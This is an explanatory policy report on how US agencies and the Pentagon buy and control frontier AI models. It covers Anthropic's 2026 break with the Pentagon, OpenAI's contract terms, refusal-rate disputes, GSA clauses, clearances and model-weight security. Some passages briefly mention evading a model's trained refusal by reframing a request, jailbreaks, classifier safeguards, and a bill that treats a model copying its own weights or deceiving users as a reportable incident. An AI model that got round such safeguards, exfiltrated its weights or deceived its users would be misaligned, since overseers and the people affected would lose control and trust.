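Civilian agencies got their models at nominal prices. The $1 ChatGPT deal of August 2025 was the first of several. By the end of September, the General Services Administration had also announced offers from Anthropic for $1, from Google for 47 cents per agency and from xAI for 42 cents. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. The prices were temporary. OpenAI's lasted a year, which gave employees time to get used to the product before their agency had to decide what it was worth.

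At these prices the government had almost no revenue to withhold from the labs, but it controlled their access to a very large workforce. In February 2026 it used that control against Anthropic. After President Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week.

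AI companies also work with the Energy Department's national laboratories, which do basic science and some of which also design nuclear weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy models at these laboratories. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

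President Trump expanded this work in November 2025 with an executive order creating the Genesis Mission to speed up research by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The following month, the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such partnerships give AI companies difficult scientific problems and expert users, which may be worth more to them than the fees.

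Anthropic's work with the laboratories was as vulnerable as its other government business. In March 2026, the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

### Why a supplier is hard to replace

The Pentagon could not drop Claude as quickly as the Treasury had. When Hegseth announced the break, he told Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. A senior official had earlier conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

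On 5 March the department set a 180-day deadline, which would have expired around 1 September. A court injunction later that month blocked the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

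Accreditation causes some of the delay. A new supplier, its cloud and its model must all pass security reviews before anyone can use the product on a secret network. Anthropic's facility clearance alone took 18 months. This gives established suppliers an advantage, but each of their new models needs testing too, which reduces it.

A model built into a larger system can take longer to remove than a chatbot used in a browser. When a contractor builds Claude into its software, its engineers write instructions that suit Claude, test how it fails and design the rest of the software around it. Another model may not follow the same instructions correctly or may return its answers in a different form. Trade associations for government contractors told the district court that some of their members would have to reengineer their products to keep their Pentagon contracts. A civilian agency that mainly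 uses a chatbot in a browser can switch it off in an afternoon, although it may not know which of its work depended on it. Three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to identify their dependencies and look for alternatives.

The break also showed that Palantir's position was safer than Anthropic's. The Pentagon replaced the model inside Palantir's Maven system but kept the system, which more than 100,000 personnel use, according to another report by Harper. Maven provides the connections to military data and the interface its users know, so Palantir can offer the department a choice of models while remaining difficult to replace.

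Users' habits also matter, but they can change. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was defending a decision he had helped make, so his account is weak evidence about which model is best, but it is better evidence that the change did not stop the work.

A shared platform makes replacement easier. If three models share a login, a security approval and access to the same files, a user can change suppliers from a menu. A department official told Vincent that the Pentagon was designing its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock". On secret networks, this works only if each alternative is already running there before a dispute begins. The Pentagon also needs enough computing power to move the work to another model, and Stanley warned in September that capacity was already a problem for the department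 and the whole industry.

Even a good platform won't help if one lab has a model the others cannot match. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, despite the ban.

### Training models on secrets

Models adapted to military work could become the hardest to replace. At present, a model on a classified network usually uses retrieved information without being trained on it. German gives the example of an analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a secure library of reports she has clearance to read and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Many such systems erase the question and answer when the session ends.

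This arrangement protects secrets because the library can be different for each reader. It also makes the model easier to replace, since the valuable reports stay in a library the government controls. The Pentagon could connect another lab's model to the same library, though it would still have to test the results.

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data center on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would continue to own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and only with a clearance. Earlier contracts had let companies train older image-recognition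 models on classified data, but this was the first sign that a company might train a large language model on it directly.

The department intended to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed. So as of March it was still preparing for a trial. The expansion Mazol described in September involved running models on classified networks, which does not require training them on the data those networks contain.

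Training on classified reports could make a model much better at military work, because it would learn vocabulary and patterns that no public model has seen. But intelligence agencies share secrets only with people who need them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, gave the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and doesn't need to read about American agents in Asia. If one model had been trained on both sets of files, that analyst might be able to get the agents' real names by asking for them. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each group of readers, but it would then have to test and update many models, and each would learn from less data.

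Training would also tie the Pentagon more closely to the lab, for the same reason as with the Navy's repair reports. The department would have to repeat the training whenever it wanted a newer model, even from the same lab. Training would also create a problem for the lab, because a copy of its most valuable property would contain state secrets and could probably never leave the government's data center.

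## Who decides what the military may do with a model?

Limits on the military's use of a model can be written into the contract, trained into the model or enforced by safeguards, which are software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The Pentagon and the supplier negotiate the contract, the supplier trains the model, and whoever runs the safeguards controls them. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed suppliers to accept contracts allowing any lawful use. Under that wording, Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's own policies determine most of the contract's limits. OpenAI accepted the wording but says its safeguards and staff will enforce firmer limits.

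### Contract, training and safeguards

Suppose an analyst wants to use a model to trace an American journalist's movements from phone records the government bought from a data broker. The supplier's contract can forbid this, but the analyst can still type the request. If the supplier can't see what users type, it may never learn of the breach.

The supplier may also have trained the model to refuse. A trained refusal works even on a network the supplier can't reach, because it is part of the model's weights. But it is not fully reliable, since the model might comply if the analyst describes the journalist as a foreign agent, or refuse a lawful request that looks similar. After delivery, neither side can easily correct such mistakes without a new version of the model.

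A safeguard is often a classifier, a program that labels prompts or answers as acceptable or unacceptable. It could block the analyst's request or alert someone to it. How much it protects the journalist depends on who sets its rules and who receives the alerts.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has all three kinds of protection. The Pentagon's version had no safeguard that could block requests or send reports to Anthropic. OpenAI says that it runs its own classifiers on its classified service and can update them after deployment. If so, OpenAI has kept a control that Anthropic did not have over the Pentagon's version of Claude.

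A company can also change its own limits. Biddle recalls that OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped a similar ban on surveillance and weapons technology in 2025. Writing a limit into a contract protects it from such changes by either side. Whether a supplier can get such a limit depends on how the government is buying, the type of contract and what the two sides negotiate, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

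### The January 2026 memorandum

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January, requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

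The order binds Pentagon officials, and a supplier still has to agree to the term. But a lab that objected could no longer hope for softer terms from another office in the department. The memorandum does not give the wording of the standard clause. A law firm's post on LexBlog noted that the department had not yet released the wording, and it does not seem to have done so since.

In the same passage, Hegseth rejected models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for choosing models. He was therefore trying to influence how suppliers train their models as well as their contract terms. He did not mention safeguards run by suppliers, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to keep its own seven weeks later.

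Hegseth also told CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this another primary criterion for future purchases. The long delay in adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil shows how ambitious this target was, although adding a new supplier presumably takes longer than updating an existing supplier's model.

A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. A new version may refuse different requests from the old one, and a 30-day deadline leaves testers little time to identify the changes.

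The memorandum also weakens suppliers' bargaining position. It requires program managers to buy AI systems with open interfaces, so that another company can connect its own parts without the main contractor's help. If the department achieves this, it can more easily replace a lab that refuses its terms.

### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

OpenAI published extracts from its classified-network agreement on 28 February 2026, the day after signing it. On 2 March it published two more clauses about surveillance and announced that the department's intelligence agencies would not use its services under the agreement.

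| Subject | What the published terms rule out | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| General use | Nothing that is lawful | Applicable law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" |
| Autonomous weapons | Using the system to direct them independently | Applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Letting the system make decisions that need a person's approval | Applies only where the same authorities require that approval |
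| Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | Deployment without rigorous testing | A Pentagon directive dated 25 January 2023 |
| Americans' private information | "Unconstrained monitoring" | Existing surveillance and intelligence law |
| Domestic law enforcement | Use in police work, with exceptions | The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law set the exceptions |
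| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | "Consistent with applicable laws"; covers only deliberate surveillance |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (announced 2 March) | All use under this agreement | A new agreement could allow it |

The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is the only outright ban that does not refer to existing law. OpenAI reported that the department had "affirmed" this exclusion but did not quote any contract language for it.

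The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's public promise. The company lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, with no exceptions. The clause forbids this only where some other rule already requires human control. The main Pentagon rule, the 2023 Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. If the directive allows a weapon to select its own targets, the clause does not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it. The sentence on testing requires checking that such a system works, but does not restrict how the system may be used.

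The surveillance terms became much stronger on 2 March. Under the February wording, the government could have argued that the analyst's search for the journalist was lawful because it had bought the phone records, and that a search for one person is not "unconstrained monitoring". The new wording explicitly mentions purchased personal data and prohibits the "deliberate tracking" of Americans, so it would seem to rule out the analyst's request.

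But an analyst might ask about a foreign suspect's contacts and also get a detailed account of several Americans. The government could say it had not surveilled them intentionally. Amodei had raised this problem with the Pentagon during Anthropic's own negotiations. The district court quotes the company's concern that using Claude for surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

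### Do the limits only follow the law?

The Intercept concludes that the agreement allows whatever the government considers legal. Some critics think existing law permits too much. A University of Oxford commentary finds significant gaps in how the law governs domestic surveillance with AI. Anthropic similarly argued to the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance the law was not written to address.

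The law could also change. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department would have to meet today's standards even if Congress or the Pentagon relaxed them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this is probably wrong. They base their argument on the published wording, 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law.

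The published text gives OpenAI only limited support. It cites the weapons directive by date, which suggests that the parties meant the 2023 version in the testing requirement. But the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The surveillance terms cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, though the year is part of the act's usual name, and Congress has amended the act many times. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

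Policy is the easier part to change because the Pentagon writes it. In the January memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered CDAO to align all the department's AI policy guidance with his strategy. If a later directive removed a requirement for human control, OpenAI would have to rely on its claim that the old standard still applied.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and will not supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". Its classifiers should let it check independently whether the military has crossed the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved, and OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

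OpenAI also argues that its cloud-only rule keeps its model out of fully autonomous weapons. The rule makes some uses much harder, such as guiding a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data center could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a connected weapon. The contract and the classifiers would have to prevent that.

The classifiers could be OpenAI's best protection, since they can stop a request before it does harm. But if one blocked a request that Pentagon lawyers consider legal, the department could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over safeguards. The published extracts do not settle which would prevail, though the redacted "System Oversight" section might.

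The cleared staff may notice misuse that a classifier misses, but they can't watch every user. Ending the contract would be a drastic response to a single violation, and OpenAI would first have to find out about it.

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. That may be true of enforcement, but Anthropic's written bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were stricter because they applied whether or not the law allowed those uses.

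This difference may help answer a question in Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*: why would the administration accept the same restrictions from OpenAI, with stronger tools to enforce them, after calling Anthropic's an attempt to seize a veto over military operations? The published restrictions are not the same, at least on weapons. The Pentagon may also have cared more about who had the final say in the contract than about filters it expected to notice only rarely.

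### What Google and xAI agreed to

Much less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted for classified work. Biddle reports that both reached follow-up agreements for classified networks after the break with Anthropic, but the released papers did not include those contracts. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon's deals with other AI firms "appear to" give it more control over how it uses their models.

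OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, but that does not show whether Google or xAI accepted them, or whether either company runs its own safeguards on classified networks. Hegseth's memorandum is the best guide to the Pentagon's request, and it suggests the Pentagon would have asked both companies to permit any lawful use.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

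A model's training may make it refuse lawful requests even if the Pentagon's contract has an "any lawful use" clause. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for instance, declined to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes. Documents released in The Intercept's lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to reduce such refusals.

The disputed wording is in a document labeled P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not describe the requests these models should stop refusing.

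OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to this language. He said the Pentagon proposed it in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the department took it out.

The Pentagon's account of the document changed. A Justice Department lawyer representing it in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

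The Intercept also obtained a page that both sides signed on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003. This supports the lawyer's first answer, but successive drafts could have had the same number, so the signatures don't prove which text OpenAI accepted. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company, which could be true even if an earlier contract contained it. OpenAI's denial is broader, and the Pentagon could test it by releasing the final P00003.

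Both sides' accounts allow that the Pentagon asked for such a model. Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. But a lab could also train a model to refuse less while keeping a separate classifier that blocks a short list of forbidden uses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's trouble with Claude showed that there are ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. Still, if OpenAI removed the trained refusals, it would have to rely more on its classifiers and contract to prevent forbidden uses.

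### Government-wide rules on how models behave

The federal government has also told labs how the models it buys should answer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the large language models that agencies buy to be truthful, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The models must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

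The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with its M-26-04 guidance. It required suppliers to document and disclose information about their models and told agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The order and the guidance both remain in force. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, told its buyers that they must comply and sent them templates for doing so. Before buying a language model, an office must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether the model meets the principles. Offices can adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase. In his memo, Tenaglia acknowledges that a contractor further from the original developer will usually have less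 to disclose.

The General Services Administration (GSA) took longer to settle its own contract clause for purchases made through the agency. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given civilian agencies much of what Hegseth wanted for the Pentagon. It granted the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to answer because of the company's "discretionary policies".

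The ban on refusals would not have required a company to retrain its model or alter the weights, so it seems to have targeted the policies and filters added around the model. An agency and its supplier could also agree to change the license for a particular order.

After strong objections from industry, GSA narrowed the license in its June draft, which would let the government use a model only for the purposes in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring. But the new draft also made the neutrality requirement stricter. It required contractors to ensure that a system followed the unbiased AI principles, whereas the March draft had asked only for "commercial efforts" to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

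GSA relaxed that duty in the final text, released at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

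The government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful.

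The clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). This would have mattered more under the March draft, whose license for any lawful purpose could easily have conflicted with a supplier's usage policy. GSA does not appear to have restored that license.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or writes a formal rule. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and GSA planned to include it in its main catalog of standing contracts from 6 November. A formal rule will need another round of public comment, for which GSA has not set a date. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the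 final version but still worried about how it would work.

These rules give the state influence over training, which an "any lawful use" clause does not. They could also affect users outside government if a lab found it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for agencies. However, "reasonable efforts" is a fairly weak duty, and a customer can usually stop using a product it dislikes. The broader testing power may matter more, because officials can add new criteria without renegotiating the contract.

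### Should a company set the limits?

The Pentagon argues against company limits on the grounds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military operates. Michael, its technology chief, argued that a single private company should not control the military's rules and policies, as Toh and Mullins report. Khlaaf, otherwise a critic of these deals, partly agrees. She told The Intercept that it is worrying to let corporations make decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, including what guardrails should constrain its use of AI.

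An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical in which xAI refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement under a future president, who would surely want to be free to drop the company. People who like one lab's limits may dislike another's. But a president can usually drop a supplier without an "any lawful use" clause. The clause instead makes the supplier give up its restrictions while it keeps the contract.

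Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement scholar at George Washington University, objects to settling these questions through purchasing at all. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but profoundly inadequate. Its terms can differ between suppliers, and the public may never see them. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* argues that only Congress can meaningfully limit the government's abuse of AI.

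Legislation would take longer than a contract amendment, and Congress might choose weaker limits than Anthropic wanted. But "any lawful use" clauses make new laws more useful, because a supplier that has accepted one relies on the law to limit how its model is used. If Congress banned warrantless searches of purchased phone records, the ban would protect a journalist whichever lab's model an analyst was using.

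## What do clearances and security rules demand of a lab?

The government clears companies as well as people, so a lab that wants to handle classified information must accept rules on who manages its secret work, which employees may do it, who may invest and when inspectors may come in. The contract for an AI model, by comparison, mostly concerns how the Pentagon uses the product. The security rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon and for civilian agencies that have agreements with it.

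### Getting a facility clearance

A facility clearance makes a company eligible for classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The main steps, from eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* and related parts of the rule, are:

1. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company, which cannot apply for itself.
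2. The company sends DCSA documents about its structure and completes a form on its foreign interests.
3. It names a senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, a facility security officer and an official to run an insider-threat program. One person may hold more than one post. All of them must be US citizens, with rare exceptions, and need personal clearances at the company's level.
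4. DCSA looks at other owners, directors and executives who can influence the company. It either clears them or lets the board formally exclude them from classified information.
5. DCSA judges whether the company has a record of lawful conduct, is under too much foreign influence or poses "an unacceptable risk to national security interests".
6. If satisfied, DCSA grants the clearance. The company needs a separate approval to store classified material on its own premises.

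The lab therefore needs a willing customer or partner before it can start, and DCSA has wide discretion in step 5.

An executive without a security clearance cannot see classified files, and the board must also affirm that this person holds no position from which to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices on classified contracts. A founder who refused a background check would therefore, at least on paper, give up much of the power to restrict the company's classified work.

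A lab may be able to limit these demands by using a subsidiary. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed their 2025 agreements through separate companies. DCSA assesses a parent and its subsidiary separately, but it can decide that the parent also needs a clearance, at the same level or higher.

DCSA does not publish a processing time for facility clearances. It handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67 percent as incomplete, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers.

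Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that DCSA granted the clearance while the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in force, and concluded that the Pentagon did not then see those limits as a security risk. So the vetting did not force Anthropic to change its policy. But DCSA finished before Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in February 2026, so it must have started by August 2024, a year before the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses". For most of the vetting, officials had little reason to press the company about its limits.

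### Inspections and insider threats

A cleared company must run an insider-threat program to gather and report signs that a cleared employee may harm national security. Its staff may have to combine badge records, network logs and personnel files that the company would otherwise keep separate. The company must also tell DCSA about changes in ownership and key managers, suspicious approaches to cleared staff and any loss of classified information. It must report suspected espionage or sabotage to the FBI.

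DCSA inspects the company's security program regularly and may arrive unannounced. Its inspectors can examine every area and container under the company's control. Investigators can also interview employees in private and obtain the personnel records of anyone under investigation. The company inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing.

In a job advertisement reposted on a careers site, Anthropic sought someone to handle clearances from application to final debriefing and to collect employees' reports of foreign travel and contacts. It wanted this person to automate the work with Claude wherever possible, but warned that much of it would remain manual because of "government constraints".

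These requirements give the government a detailed view of how a lab protects secrets and who works with them, but they give inspectors no right to direct the lab's research or decide what its commercial models will answer.

### Foreign owners and proxy boards

DCSA also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The foreign interest does not have to be a majority owner. DCSA considers the size of the stake, any foreign government's role, that country's record of spying on the United States and the sensitivity of the information the company would have access to.

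If it finds a problem with ownership, DCSA can choose from several remedies:

| Foreign investor's position | Typical remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the investor and its shares, and certifies each year that the investor remains shut out of classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but no effective control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
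| Effectively owns or controls the company | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a voice on the board but not a majority; access to Top Secret and some other information usually needs a separate national-interest finding |
| Effectively owns or controls the company | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens whom the government has approved vote the investor's shares and join the board |

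A proxy board changes a company the most. The proxy holders must have had no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner, and they exercise the owner's rights independently. The owner still benefits financially and may keep a veto over a few major decisions, such as a merger or bankruptcy. In return, the company can compete for classified work without special limits on its access.

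Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a permanent security committee of cleared directors. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to replace the facility security officer.

A proxy board is probably the furthest the security rules go into corporate control. The US government can veto the people who vote a large block of a private company's shares, though it does not tell them how to vote. It has this veto only if the company has a foreign owner and wants classified work. A lab with only American investors would never face a proxy board, however much officials disliked its policies.

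Investors linked to Gulf governments have put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If an investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough to address the foreign influence. A right to a seat would probably call for a security control agreement. No DCSA finding on any of these investors seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lab already operates under one of these remedies. Since DCSA cleared Anthropic, it must have considered any foreign influence there acceptable at the time, with or without conditions.

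Foreign influence can also come through loans and sales. If a lab earned much of its income from a Gulf government's data center project, DCSA could ask it to find other customers, renegotiate the contract or separate the staff who do classified work. The lab would also have to report ongoing talks that might lead to foreign control. The government could therefore learn about an investment early enough to object, and its objection could affect business unrelated to the Pentagon.

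The Pentagon proposed a rule on 7 May 2026 that would extend these reviews to many contractors and subcontractors on unclassified work. They would have to disclose their owners and, where necessary, accept measures to reduce the risk of foreign influence, according to Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). Armstrong Teasdale's *DOD's FOCI Expansion Proposal* (2026) puts the threshold at contracts worth more than $5 million. Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) notes that a senior official could also apply the requirements to some commercial-type contracts.

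In its July comments on the proposed rule, CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, supported the aim of protecting national security. The rule would amend the Pentagon's procurement regulations, so it might not cover the labs' prototype agreements, which are exempt from most of those regulations.

### What a personal clearance changes

To see classified information, an employee needs a government clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know" for a particular contract. The company must keep its clearance requests to a minimum and may not build a reserve of cleared staff for future work.

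A foreign citizen with rare and urgently needed skills can get limited access to Secret or Confidential information, but not to Top Secret or intelligence information. A lab that recruits worldwide must therefore assign some work by citizenship. Suppose a Canadian researcher designed the tests that show when a model is deceiving its users. If the model behaved strangely while analyzing intelligence reports, she could not see those reports, and an American colleague who knew less about the tests would have to investigate.

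Even two cleared colleagues can discuss a secret only if both need it for their work. A cleared engineer might be unable to tell the head of safety research why a model needs changing. The lab would have to clear enough senior technical staff to make such decisions, or leave the decisions to people who know the military work but not the whole model.

A standard Pentagon clause, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), prohibits a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about a contract or a related program without written approval. The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the release. The clause exempts information that is already public and work that the contracting officer has designated in writing as fundamental research. A prototype agreement need not include this clause, but where it applies, a lab that found a safety failure during the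 contract would need approval or an exception to publish it, even if the lab thought the public should know.

A clearance does not make everything a lab invents secret. The government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Work that a company does outside a classified contract can be classified only if it also incorporates classified information the company already had access to. The Energy Department, however, may classify some privately generated information about nuclear weapons. A lab that tested whether its model could help design a nuclear bomb might therefore produce secrets even without a classified contract.

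An employee can give up a clearance, but the company must report the decision and the reason to the government. An engineer who objects to a military project may hesitate to put that objection on record, though the rule does not treat it as misconduct.

If the government suspends or revokes someone's clearance, the company must immediately stop that person's access to classified information. It does not have to fire them, but an engineer whose work is all classified may have nothing left to do. But the company's senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official must all remain eligible for a clearance, so the company would have to replace any of them who lost one or risk losing its own clearance.

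DCSA can also act against the company itself:

- **Invalidation** stops the company from bidding on or winning new classified work. It may continue existing contracts if the customer agrees.
- **Revocation** follows when the company cannot or will not protect classified information or comply with the rule.
- **Administrative termination** requires no wrongdoing. DCSA can end a clearance because the company no longer needs access.

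A dispute over a usage policy does not fit the stated grounds for revoking a clearance, although DCSA has some discretion in judging what is an "unacceptable risk". Administrative termination would be simpler than revocation after a customer left. No public record seems to show whether Anthropic still holds its clearance, but the National Security Agency reportedly uses its Mythos model, which suggests that at least one agency might still want Anthropic to have one.

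### New requirements for model weights

A facility clearance protects the government's secrets, which usually do not include a lab's commercial model weights. A thief could copy the weights from an ordinary company server without touching any classified information. Congress tried to close this gap in the defense authorization act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

Section 1513 of the act orders the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, covering weights, source code, training data and development methods (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must address insider threats, theft, tampering and "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a model learns from). It must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

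The Pentagon must then put these requirements into its contract rules or "take other similar action". The requirements would apply to companies with a "contract or other agreement", wording broad enough to include prototype agreements. In *CMMC for AI?* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the framework to join the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity certification program for contractors.

Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. It set no deadline for finishing the framework but required a progress update by mid-June 2026. A lab does not have to follow the framework until the Pentagon adds it to a contract or regulation.

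A companion provision, Section 1512, gave the Pentagon the same 180 days to write a security policy for its own use of AI and required it to report to Congress by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must cover threats such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

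These provisions are more likely to be strictly enforced than some other safety measures in the act, because Hegseth also wants secure AI. A Lawfare analysis identifies cybersecurity as one area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for dangerous behavior, predicted in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that the act would speed up work on AI security.

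The 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was not yet law in mid-October 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

One amendment proposed for the House version would go well beyond security rules. The June text, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), calls for an assessment of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence, and for strategies to protect the weights of advanced models. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, which calls for a study of the Manhattan Project approach but would not start such a project.

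Two Senate bills focus on what labs must report. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. Its definition of an incident includes theft of weights, foreign infiltration and a model's attempt to copy out its own weights. It also includes previously undisclosed behavior, such as deception or a marked increase in the ability to automate AI research.

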